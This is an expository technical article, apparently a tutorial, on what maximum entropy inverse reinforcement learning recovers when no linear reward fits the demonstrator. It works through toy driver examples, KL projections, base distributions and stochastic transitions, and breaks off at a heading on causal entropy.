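# What maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds when no linear reward fits the demonstrator

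## Demonstrations, linear rewards and soft-optimal policies

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method for explaining the recorded behaviour of a person or system, called the demonstrator. From a record such as a taxi driver's routes, it infers a reward, which is a rule that scores each action in each situation and under which the behaviour makes sense. An analyst chooses a list of features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and the method fits one weight to each. Even when no set of weights reproduces the behaviour, the method returns weights, and the policy they produce has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the demonstrator among all the policies that weights on these features can produce.

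### Decision processes, trajectories and features

A Markov decision process describes a task in which each action affects the situation in which the next is taken. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. For example, a driver might have to cover two stretches of road, each by quiet street (Q) or main road (M). The state is the next stretch and the road the driver has just used. The actions are Q and M, and their outcomes are deterministic.

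A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A driver who tosses a fair coin before every stretch has $\pi(Q \mid s) = 1/2$ everywhere. A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete sequence of states and actions, from start to end, and the road example has four of them: QQ, QM, MQ and MM. Once a policy acts in an environment, every trajectory has a probability, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as a product over the steps:

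$$p_\pi(\tau) = P(s_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1,a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid s_2)\cdots$$

These probabilities together form the trajectory distribution. The coin-tosser takes each route with probability 1/4. Driver A, the demonstrator in the example, takes QQ with probability 0.6, QM with 0.1, MQ with 0.1 and MM with 0.2. Driver A's policy is therefore to choose the quiet street on the first stretch with probability 0.7. On the second stretch, the probability of choosing the quiet street is 6/7 after a quiet street and 1/3 after a main road.

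A feature is a number computed from a state and an action. With several features, $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of them. The only feature here equals 1 for Q and 0 for M, so that its total over a trajectory is the number of quiet stretches. The method assumes a linear reward,

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a),$$

and the span is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights $\theta$ can produce. The driver's span is very small. It contains a fixed bonus or penalty per quiet stretch and nothing else; a reward for staying on the same kind of road lies outside it.

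Feature expectations are the average total of each feature over a trajectory, $\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\big]$. Driver A's single feature expectation is $2(0.6) + 1(0.1) + 1(0.1) + 0(0.2) = 1.4$ quiet stretches. (Many papers discount later steps. With two stretches there is no need.)

### From a reward to probabilities

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that collects as much of a given reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Classical optimality links the two poorly because it doesn't allow for suboptimal choices. If quiet stretches carry a positive weight, the optimal driver takes QQ every time, so a single trip on the main road refutes the model. A model of real people has to turn rewards into probabilities, usually by using entropy.

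The entropy of a distribution $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$. It measures uncertainty, in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair choice between Q and M has entropy 0.69, a choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.33, and a certain choice has zero. A soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

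The number $\beta > 0$ is the temperature, the price of randomness in units of reward. For any reward and any positive temperature there is exactly one such policy, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, and it has an explicit form. Writing $U$ for the value of an action and $V$ for the value of a state,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(U(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad U(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{U(s,a)/\beta}.$$

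We compute these backwards from the last step, after which $V$ is zero. On a single stretch with weight 1 on the quiet street, the soft-optimal driver takes Q with probability $e/(1+e) = 0.73$ at temperature 1. The probability is 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. We use temperature 1 from here on.

Gleave and Toyer treat the entropy bonus as a way to model a demonstrator's lapses as random mistakes, which is useful in practice because every recorded trajectory, however poor, gets a positive probability. Econometricians derive the same formula by assuming that the agent always picks the best action, but that each action's payoff includes an independent random shock the analyst cannot see. When the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve common in the study of extremes, the choice probabilities are identical to the soft-optimal ones, so *Inverse Reinforcement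 Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats the two models as mathematically the same. Choice data alone cannot distinguish the two interpretations, but the results on what the method fits hold under either.

Comparing a fitted policy with a demonstrator takes one more quantity. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

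The KL divergence is the average extra surprise from predicting with $q$ when $p$ generates the data, where the surprise at seeing $\tau$ is $-\log q(\tau)$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when $q$ gives zero probability to a trajectory that $p$ produces. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. If a driver takes Q on a single stretch with probability 0.9, predicting with a fair coin gives a divergence of $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 = 0.37$ nats, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.51. Forward KL puts the demonstrator first and averages over the demonstrator's trajectories, while reverse KL averages over those of the fitted policy.

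### Where the method came from

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observed that competent drivers can demonstrate how they trade speed against distance to the next car but cannot write it down, and that engineers who try to do it for them end up adjusting the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. They assumed a reward linear in known features, so the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ is $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of reward weights and $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's feature expectations. An imitator whose feature expectations equal the demonstrator's therefore gets the same expected total reward as the demonstrator under every reward in the span of the features, including the unknown true one. Their algorithm looks for policies that match feature expectations, and it may never recover the true weights.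 They also showed that when the true reward lies slightly outside the span, the imitator's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest error of the linear approximation. This bounds the loss in performance but does not determine which behaviour the imitator ends up with.

And feature matching leaves that wide open. Driver A averages 1.4 quiet stretches, but so does a driver who takes QQ with probability 0.7 and MM with 0.3, and so does one who always starts on the quiet street and stays on it four times in ten. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed to two ambiguities. Many rewards make the same policy optimal (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal), and many policies have the same feature expectations. Their remedy addressed the second. They took over a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes had formulated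 in 1957 for statistical mechanics: where partial knowledge leaves many distributions open, choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would commit itself to something the knowledge does not support. Among all distributions over paths with the right feature expectations, the one with the highest entropy has the form

$$p_\theta(\tau) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \phi(\tau)}, \qquad \phi(\tau) = \sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t),$$

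when actions have certain outcomes. Paths with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward. The multipliers that enforce the matching turn out to be the weights of a linear reward, which is how a criterion for choosing among behaviours came to deliver a reward as well. It does not remove the first ambiguity in general. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the non-uniqueness of the reward as a long-standing difficulty of the field.

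Ziebart and colleagues first applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data, modelled the road network as a decision process with more than 300,000 states, and described each path by 22 counts, which recorded the miles of each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. On trips held back from the fitting, the model's most probable route matched the driver's actual route over 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time.

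When actions had random outcomes, the 2008 method had to assume that this randomness barely affects behaviour. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) dropped that assumption in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* by maximising causal entropy, which is the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened before it. The solution is the soft-optimal policy above. They also called feature matching under ordinary optimality "fundamentally ill-posed", because usually no truly optimal policy matches a real demonstrator's features, whereas many random policies do.

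### When no weight fits

All of this uses the demonstrator's feature expectations and nothing else about the demonstrator. Whether the assumed model could have generated the behaviour is a separate matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the problem well-specified if some reward in the class has a soft-optimal policy with exactly the demonstrator's trajectory distribution, and misspecified otherwise. For linear rewards, with $p_E$ for the demonstrator's distribution and $\pi_\theta$ for the soft-optimal policy of $r_\theta$, misspecification means

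$$p_{\pi_\theta} \neq p_E \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Driver A is such a case. Suppose a quiet stretch is worth $\theta$. At the second stretch the action values are $\theta$ for Q and 0 for M, whichever road came first, so the state value is $V = \log(1+e^\theta)$ in both cases. At the first stretch the action values are $\theta + V$ and $V$. The common term $V$ cancels, and the driver takes the quiet street on each stretch with the same probability

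$$p = \frac{e^\theta}{1+e^\theta},$$

regardless of what happened on the other. Any weight therefore makes the two choices independent, with probabilities $p^2$ for QQ, $p(1-p)$ for QM and for MQ, and $(1-p)^2$ for MM. Independence has a simple signature: the probability of QQ times that of MM equals the probability of QM times that of MQ. For driver A the first product is 0.12 and the second 0.01. One can pick $\theta$ to get a single route right. A weight of about 1.23 gives QQ its 0.6, but then QM and MQ come out at 0.17 each instead of 0.1, and MM at 0.05 instead of 0.2.

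The definition refers to a class of rewards, and the choice of class matters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* includes a short lemma showing that any policy giving every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for the reward $r(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s)$. Under this reward, $V(s) = \log\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$ in every state, so the formula for the soft-optimal policy returns $\pi$. Driver A's policy meets the lemma's condition, so a free reward for each state and action would fit it perfectly, though that reward would only restate the behaviour in another notation. The most likely source of misspecification is therefore a reward outside the span of the features. A dislike of changing roads would produce driver A's pattern, but no weight on the number of quiet stretches can express it. This is a real risk because features were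 picked by hand for a long time. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists both Abbeel and Ng and Ziebart and colleagues among the early works that relied on hand-selected features, and describes the limits of linear models as inherent.

Adding features does not fix every case, because the demonstrator may respond to history that the state does not record. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define the state of a system so that, given the present state and future inputs, the past makes no difference to what follows. An analyst's states may not meet this definition for the demonstrator's choices. If the state recorded only which stretch comes next, and not the road just used, every policy in the model would choose the second road without regard to the first. Even the lemma's free reward could not then reproduce driver A.

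A third source is randomness of a different form from the one the model assumes. This can be serious, but a demonstrator who is merely more or less erratic than the analyst supposed is no problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an expert with a different temperature is equivalent to one with rescaled weights, so long as the analyst has not capped the weights too tightly. For example, a driver with weight 1 and temperature 0.5 behaves exactly like one with weight 2 and temperature 1. In the limiting case, the demonstrator never errs and always drives QQ. No finite weight gives exactly this distribution, although large weights come arbitrarily close.

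Rescaling the reward cannot make the maximum entropy model fit a demonstrator whose randomness enters at a different point in the decision. Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with one in which a driver at each junction weighs every turn by the best route still available after it. If three equally good routes connect two towns and two of them share their first road, this driver chooses evenly at the first junction and again at the second. The separate route then has a probability of 50%, and the two that share a road have 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. If the three routes also have the same features, it does so for every choice of weights and cannot reproduce the 50-25-25 split.

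The last source is a population with different aims. The Pittsburgh study fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, which Ziebart and colleagues called their "collective utility function". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the standard way to handle several demonstrators, which also gives them all the same reward and lets only their temperatures differ. But the pooled behavior of people who want different things does not match the behavior of one person who wants the average. Suppose that "driver A" is really the pooled record of fifteen drivers who make equally many trips. Eleven of them take the quiet street with probability 0.9 on each stretch and four take it with probability 0.15, always independently. Each of the fifteen fits the linear model perfectly, with a weight of 2.20 for the first group and −1.73 for the second. Pooled, their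 trips are QQ with probability 0.6, QM with 0.1, MQ with 0.1 and MM with 0.2, which are exactly the probabilities for a single driver who dislikes changing roads.

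## The closest distribution when actions have certain outcomes

For driver A, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning returns a weight of 0.847 on the quiet street. A soft-optimal driver with that weight takes the quiet street with probability 0.7 on each stretch, so the routes QQ, QM, MQ and MM get probabilities 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. Driver A takes these routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Both drivers average 1.4 quiet stretches per trip.

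We can find these numbers by searching all behaviours with 1.4 quiet stretches per trip for the one with the highest entropy, or by searching all soft-optimal policies for the one with the smallest forward KL from driver A. The two searches always give the same answer, and the proof takes only a few lines when actions have certain outcomes.

Suppose every trip starts in the same state, since a random start would count as a random outcome. The actions then determine the trajectory, and every distribution over trajectories has a policy that produces it, provided the policy can depend on earlier steps. So we can choose a trajectory distribution first and then find a policy that produces it.

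### From matched features to exponential weights

Write $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's feature expectations. The maximum entropy problem is

$$\max_p \; H(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \mu_E, \qquad \sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1.$$

The usual tool for maximising under constraints is the Lagrangian. It adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier, a number that we choose at the end so that the constraint holds:

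$$\mathcal{L}(p,\theta,\nu) = -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau) - \mu_E\Big) + \nu\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to a single probability $p(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot\phi(\tau) + \nu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(\tau) = e^{\nu-1}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}.$$

The factor $e^{\nu-1}$ is the same for every trajectory and only has to make the probabilities sum to one. Hence

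$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_\tau e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}.$$

Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so if a member of the family matches the features, it is the only distribution that maximises entropy under those constraints.

For driver A we can also find the maximum directly. Let $x$ be the probability of QQ. An average of 1.4 quiet stretches then forces MM to have probability $x - 0.4$ and leaves $1.4 - 2x$ for QM and MQ together. Entropy is highest when those two share it equally, with $0.7 - x$ each. Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives

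$$(0.7-x)^2 = x\,(x-0.4),$$

and its only solution is $x = 0.49$. The equation is the signature of independence again. We did not ask for independent choices. They come out because any dependence between the two stretches would lower the entropy without helping to match the feature. The resulting entropy is 1.222 nats, against 1.089 for driver A and 0.611 for the driver who takes QQ with probability 0.7 and MM with 0.3.

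The members of the family are also exactly the distributions that soft-optimal policies produce. At temperature 1, a soft-optimal policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $e^{r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)}$, where $s'$ is the state to which the action leads. When we multiply these probabilities along a trajectory, each $V(s')$ cancels against the $-V$ of the following step. Only the total reward and the value of the starting state remain:

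$$p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau) = e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau) - V(s_1)}.$$

This is $p_\theta$, with $\log Z(\theta) = V(s_1)$. In the road example, both sides equal $2\log(1+e^\theta)$. The maximisation included policies that depend on the whole trip so far, but the optimal policy depends only on the current state.

### The dual problem is maximum likelihood

The multipliers still need values. Substituting $p_\theta$ into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the weights alone, which optimisation theorists call the dual. Since $\log p_\theta(\tau) = \theta\cdot\phi(\tau) - \log Z(\theta)$, the entropy of $p_\theta$ is $\log Z(\theta) - \theta\cdot\mu(\theta)$, where $\mu(\theta)$ stands for the feature expectations of $p_\theta$. The term $\theta\cdot\mu(\theta)$ cancels against the one in the feature constraint, and we get

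$$g(\theta) = \log Z(\theta) - \theta\cdot\mu_E.$$

The right multipliers minimise $g$. Compare this with the average log-probability that $p_\theta$ assigns to the demonstrator's trajectories:

$$\sum_\tau p_E(\tau)\log p_\theta(\tau) = \theta\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(\theta) = -g(\theta).$$

Minimising the dual therefore means maximising the likelihood. Ziebart and colleagues used this equivalence when they motivated their model by maximum entropy and then fitted it to the taxi trips by maximum likelihood. The equivalence holds for exponential families in general, so Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) can treat maximum likelihood and maximum entropy as two views of one solution in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. They point out that the entropy view also explains where the exponential form comes from.

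### The slope of the forward KL

Likelihood and forward KL differ by a constant. Writing out the divergence gives

$$D(p_E \,\|\, p_\theta) = -H(p_E) - \theta\cdot\mu_E + \log Z(\theta).$$

The demonstrator enters through an entropy that does not depend on the weights and through the feature expectations. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives $\sum_\tau \phi(\tau)e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}/Z(\theta)$, which is $\mu(\theta)$, so the gradient is

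$$\nabla_\theta D(p_E \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mu(\theta) - \mu_E.$$

Differentiating the divergence twice with respect to the weights gives the covariance matrix of the feature totals under $p_\theta$. Covariance matrices are positive semidefinite, so the divergence is convex in the weights and any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The gradient is zero exactly when the expected feature totals under $p_\theta$ match the demonstrator's.

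Nowhere does this argument assume that the demonstrator belongs to the family. If some weights reproduce the demonstrator, the minimum is zero. If none do, the minimum is positive, and the same equation $\mu(\theta) = \mu_E$ locates it. That settles the question for certain outcomes: a fit by feature matching is the projection, whether or not the model is right. (For a driver who always takes QQ, the minimum is a limit that no finite weight reaches.)

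For driver A the divergence is

$$D(\theta) = -1.089 - 1.4\,\theta + 2\log(1+e^\theta),$$

with slope $2p - 1.4$, where $p = e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$ is the probability of a quiet stretch. The slope is zero at $p = 0.7$, which means $\theta = \log(0.7/0.3) = \log(7/3) = 0.847$. There the divergence is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.49} + 2\cdot 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.21} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.09} = 0.133 \text{ nats}.$$

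With a weight of zero, which makes every route equally likely, the KL divergence is 0.297. A weight of 1.23 gives QQ, the most common route, its correct probability of 0.6 and lowers the divergence to 0.163. That is still higher than the fit's divergence, because the match on the other three routes worsens by more than the match on QQ improves.

At the fitted weights, the demonstrator and $p_\theta$ have the same average features. Because $-\log p_\theta$ is linear in the features, its average under the demonstrator equals the entropy of $p_\theta$. The remaining divergence is therefore the entropy of $p_\theta$ minus the demonstrator's entropy, $1.222 - 1.089 = 0.133$.

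The gradient also gives an algorithm for finding the weights. It starts from zero weights, raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the model does, lowers the others, and repeats. If each step changes the weight by the full difference between demonstrator and model, the weight for driver A goes 0.40, 0.60, 0.71, 0.77 and on towards 0.847. Each step needs the model's feature expectations, but a city has too many trajectories to list. Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination to get action probabilities, then forwards from the start to count how often the model visits each road. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that the published versions of these two passes compute the expectations only approximately, and they derived exact ones. A fit with approximate expectations matches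 the features only approximately, so it lands near the projection rather than on it.

The closest member of an exponential family can still be far from its target, as an example without actions shows. In *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995) fitted an exponential family to the spellings of English words. Their first feature marked lower-case letters. Its best weight was about 1.944, which makes a string with a lower-case letter in a given position about seven times as likely as the same string with some other character there. Samples from this model include "xevo" and "ijjiir", even though no other weight on that feature brings the model closer to English. They then added features one at a time, choosing each for the largest estimated drop in KL divergence. With 1,000 features, the samples included "there", "homes" and "conists".

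### One point with two descriptions

With all weights at zero, $p_\theta$ is the uniform distribution over trajectories. Call it the base distribution $q_0$. If there are $N$ trajectories, then

$$D(p \,\|\, q_0) = \log N - H(p),$$

so maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence to $q_0$. The fitted distribution $p^*$ is therefore the member of the model family nearest the demonstrator, and it is also the member of the feature-matching set nearest the base distribution. In these two minimisations the unknown distribution sits on opposite sides of the divergence, which makes their agreement look like luck.

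The reason is an identity. Take any distribution $p$ in the feature-matching set and any weights $\theta$. Then

$$D(p \,\|\, p_\theta) = D(p \,\|\, p^*) + D(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

To prove it, subtract the first term on the right from the left-hand side. The terms in $\log p$ cancel and leave

$$D(p \,\|\, p_\theta) - D(p \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)}.$$

Both $p^*$ and $p_\theta$ belong to the family, so $\log \frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)} = (\theta^* - \theta)\cdot\phi(\tau) + \log Z(\theta) - \log Z(\theta^*)$. This is linear in the features plus a constant, so its average depends only on the feature expectations. Since $p$ and $p^*$ have the same feature expectations, the average under $p$ equals the average under $p^*$, which is $D(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta)$ by definition.

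Both descriptions follow at once. Put the demonstrator in for $p$ and let $\theta$ vary: the right-hand side is smallest when its last term is zero, at $p_\theta = p^*$. Put the base distribution in for $p_\theta$ and let $p$ range over the feature-matching set: now the middle term has to be zero, and again $p = p^*$. For driver A and the uniform distribution the identity reads

$$0.297 = 0.133 + 0.165$$

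up to rounding. The weight of 1.23 gives another check, $0.163 = 0.133 + 0.030$.

Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated such identities as analogues of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. In this analogy, the demonstrator, the fitted distribution and any other member of the family form a right triangle with the right angle at the fitted distribution. Csiszar advised caution with geometric intuition and gave an example with infinitely many linear constraints in which the equality weakens to an inequality. This cannot happen with finitely many features and trajectories. For that case, Della Pietra and colleagues proved that exactly one distribution satisfies the matching condition and belongs to the family or its limits, and that either minimisation finds it. They remarked that the result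 was already well known.

### Conflicting names

Sources for these results use the word "projection" for different things. Csiszar defined the I-projection of a distribution $R$ onto a convex set as the member $Q$ of the set with the smallest $D(Q \,\|\, R)$. In his terms, $p^*$ is the I-projection of the base distribution onto the feature-matching set.

Osa and colleagues also use the name I-projection for a minimisation over the left-hand argument, but they project the demonstrator onto the model family. The result is the policy with the smallest reverse KL, which in general does not match the features. They call the policy with the smallest forward KL the moment projection, or M-projection, because it does match them. Their warning not to confuse the maximum entropy principle with the I-projection is correct under their definition but would be false under Csiszar's.

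"Forward" and "reverse" are not much help either, because under one convention a reverse projection minimises forward KL. *Minimization Problems Based on Relative α-Entropy* (2014), which generalises Csiszar's theory, uses "forward projection" for a minimisation over a set defined by linear constraints, such as the feature-matching set, and "reverse projection" for a companion problem in robust statistics.

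| Minimised quantity | Candidates | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| $D(p_E \,\Vert\, p_\theta)$ | soft-optimal policies | moment projection, M-projection, reverse projection, maximum likelihood |
| $D(p \,\Vert\, q_0)$ | feature-matching set | I-projection in information geometry, forward projection, maximum entropy |
| $D(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_E)$ | soft-optimal policies | I-projection in imitation learning |

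The top two rows have the same solution $p^*$. The bottom row generally has another.

### The base distribution

So far the base has been uniform over trajectories, which is a choice and not a neutral starting point. Nothing in the argument needs it. For any base distribution $q_0$ that gives every trajectory a positive probability, minimising $D(p \,\|\, q_0)$ over the feature-matching set leads through the same Lagrangian to

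$$p_\theta(\tau) \propto q_0(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}.$$

The gradient and the Pythagorean identity keep their form. What changes is the family in which we look for the closest member.

Snoswell and colleagues derived maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning from this KL problem. Their reference contains the starting and transition probabilities and no action probabilities. With a fixed start and certain outcomes it equals 1 for every possible trajectory, so it sums to the number of trajectories, and the divergence from it is simply $-H(p)$. (A reference that does not sum to one is harmless here; Csiszar noted that physicists use such references routinely.)

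The same formulation covers the method in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011). Its reference distribution is the trajectory distribution of a baseline policy $\pi_0$, which the analyst picks. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that this method and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning are the same model with different reference distributions, and that they coincide for trajectories of equal length if the baseline policy is uniform. The second conclusion also requires every state to have the same number of available actions.

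Where that condition fails, a uniform choice of actions and a uniform choice of trajectories are different assumptions. The driver who chooses evenly at each junction splits three routes with the same features 50-25-25. The maximum entropy model splits them evenly, which is 0.059 nats away from the driver's distribution. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a uniform baseline policy starts from the 50-25-25 split and fits the driver exactly, so whether the model is misspecified for this driver depends on the base distribution.

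Boularias and colleagues chose their base for a practical reason: they wanted to fit rewards for systems that nobody can model accurately, such as a ball on a string that a robot has to toss into a cup. The transition probabilities appear in both the base and the fitted distribution, so they cancel from the ratio, and the analyst can estimate the model's feature expectations by running some policy, recording its trajectories and reweighting them. In a simulated 50-by-50 grid with ten demonstrations, ten random trajectories were enough to find a reward close to the true one. Maximum entropy with a transition model learned from the samples missed the high reward at the goal, but Boularias and colleagues attributed this to the inaccurate transition model, so the comparison is no evidence about which base is better.

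The samples can come from a policy other than the baseline policy, because the choice of sampling policy affects only the accuracy of the estimate. Changing the baseline policy would change what is being estimated. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a successor, guided cost learning, that uses the freedom to choose the sampling policy by improving it as the reward estimate improves.

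When actions are continuous, the base distribution has to be chosen explicitly. A robot arm that can apply any force has no uniform distribution over its actions, because a constant density over an unbounded range cannot integrate to one. *Pareto-Optimal Entropy-Regularized Trajectory Optimization* (2026) handles the same difficulty in planning by restricting the uniform base to a bounded region of adjustments. Within that region, the divergence is again a constant minus the entropy. As an alternative, the paper uses a Gaussian base centred on a known control law, which draws the solution towards that law.

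For driver A the base matters a good deal. Consider a baseline driver who chooses the first road by a fair coin and then stays on the same kind of road with probability 0.8. The base probabilities of QQ, QM, MQ and MM are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The feature is still the number of quiet stretches, and its expectation must still be 1.4. With $w = e^\theta$, that condition is

$$\frac{0.8w^2 + 0.2w}{0.4w^2 + 0.2w + 0.4} = 1.4, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 3w^2 - w - 7 = 0,$$

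which gives $w = 1.703$ and a weight of 0.533. The fitted probabilities are about 0.610, 0.090, 0.090 and 0.210, very close to driver A's, and the divergence falls from 0.133 to about 0.0015 nats. A baseline driver with the opposite habit, who changes roads with probability 0.8, makes the fit much worse.

| Base (QQ, QM, MQ, MM) | Weight | Fitted probabilities | KL from driver A |
|---|---|---|---|
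| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.847 | 0.490, 0.210, 0.210, 0.090 | 0.133 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.533 | 0.610, 0.090, 0.090, 0.210 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.747 | 0.413, 0.287, 0.287, 0.013 | 0.568 |

All three fits average 1.4 quiet stretches, and each is the closest in its own family. They differ because the weight cannot touch the dependence between the two roads. In the ratio

$$\frac{p(QQ)\,p(MM)}{p(QM)\,p(MQ)}$$

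the factors of $e^\theta$ cancel, so every fit inherits this ratio from its base. It is 1 for the uniform base, 16 for the driver who tends to stay and 1/16 for the driver who tends to change. For driver A it is 12.

A baseline policy therefore works like an extra reward term, $\log\pi_0(a \mid s)$, which the analyst fixes in advance and the fitting does not change. By the same cancellation as before, the soft-optimal policy for the reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \log\pi_0(a \mid s)$ produces exactly $q_0(\tau)e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}$, up to normalisation. If the probability of staying is 0.776 instead of 0.8, the base has a ratio of 12, the fit to driver A is exact and the weight is 0.549. But to choose 0.776, the analyst would already have to know how much driver A dislikes changing roads, which the feature leaves out.

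## The closest policy when outcomes are partly random

In the proof for deterministic outcomes, we first chose a trajectory distribution and then found a policy that produces it. This does not work when outcomes are random, because a policy sets only the probabilities of the actions. The environment sets the probabilities of what follows them, so most trajectory distributions can't be produced by any policy. A search through all trajectory distributions can therefore return one that no policy produces.

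Suppose a driver can take the usual road (the safe action), which scores 0, or a shortcut over a railway line (the risky action), which scores 1 if the barrier is open and 0 if it is closed. The barrier is open half the time. The next state records only whether the driver scored 1, and the single feature is 1 if so and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator, driver B, takes the shortcut with probability 0.8. The trajectories "safe", "risky and open" and "risky and closed" therefore have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the feature averages 0.4.

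### Matching the features with the wrong odds

Extended to random outcomes, the model that Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{q(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad q(\tau) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1,a_1)\,P(s_3 \mid s_2,a_2)\cdots$$

We call this the trajectory model. The factor $q$ is the reference distribution in Snoswell and colleagues' derivation, which minimises a KL divergence and replaced an argument they describe as heuristic. The derivation is sound, but it allows every distribution that matches the features, including those in which the barrier is open more than half the time.

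For driver B, $q$ is 1 for the safe trajectory and 1/2 for each of the risky ones. Writing $w = e^\theta$, we need

$$\frac{w/2}{1 + w/2 + 1/2} = \frac{w}{3+w} = 0.4,$$

which gives $w = 2$ and a weight of 0.69. The three trajectories get probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In other words, the trajectory model takes the risk with probability 0.6 and finds the barrier open on two thirds of those occasions. Real drivers have no influence on the barrier. One who takes the risk with probability 0.6 scores 0.3 on average, not 0.4.

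The same calculation for other demonstrators gives the following.

| Demonstrator's probability of risk | Average score | Fitted probability of risk | Fitted chance of an open barrier | Score of the fitted policy on a real road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The fitted policy matches only the driver who tosses a coin, because the fitted weight is then zero and leaves the odds unchanged. In every other row, the fitted policy is too close to a coin toss. When the driver always takes the shortcut, the fitted policy takes it only two times in three.

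The divergence from $q$ equals the average divergence of the fitted transition probabilities from the true ones, minus the entropy of the actions. With the true odds, an average score of 0.4 requires a risk probability of 0.8, which gives an action entropy of 0.500 nats. The trajectory model has an action entropy of 0.673 nats, and its false odds add only 0.034 nats to the divergence. The gain in entropy is larger than this addition, so the divergence is smallest at a distribution with the wrong odds.

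### Causal entropy

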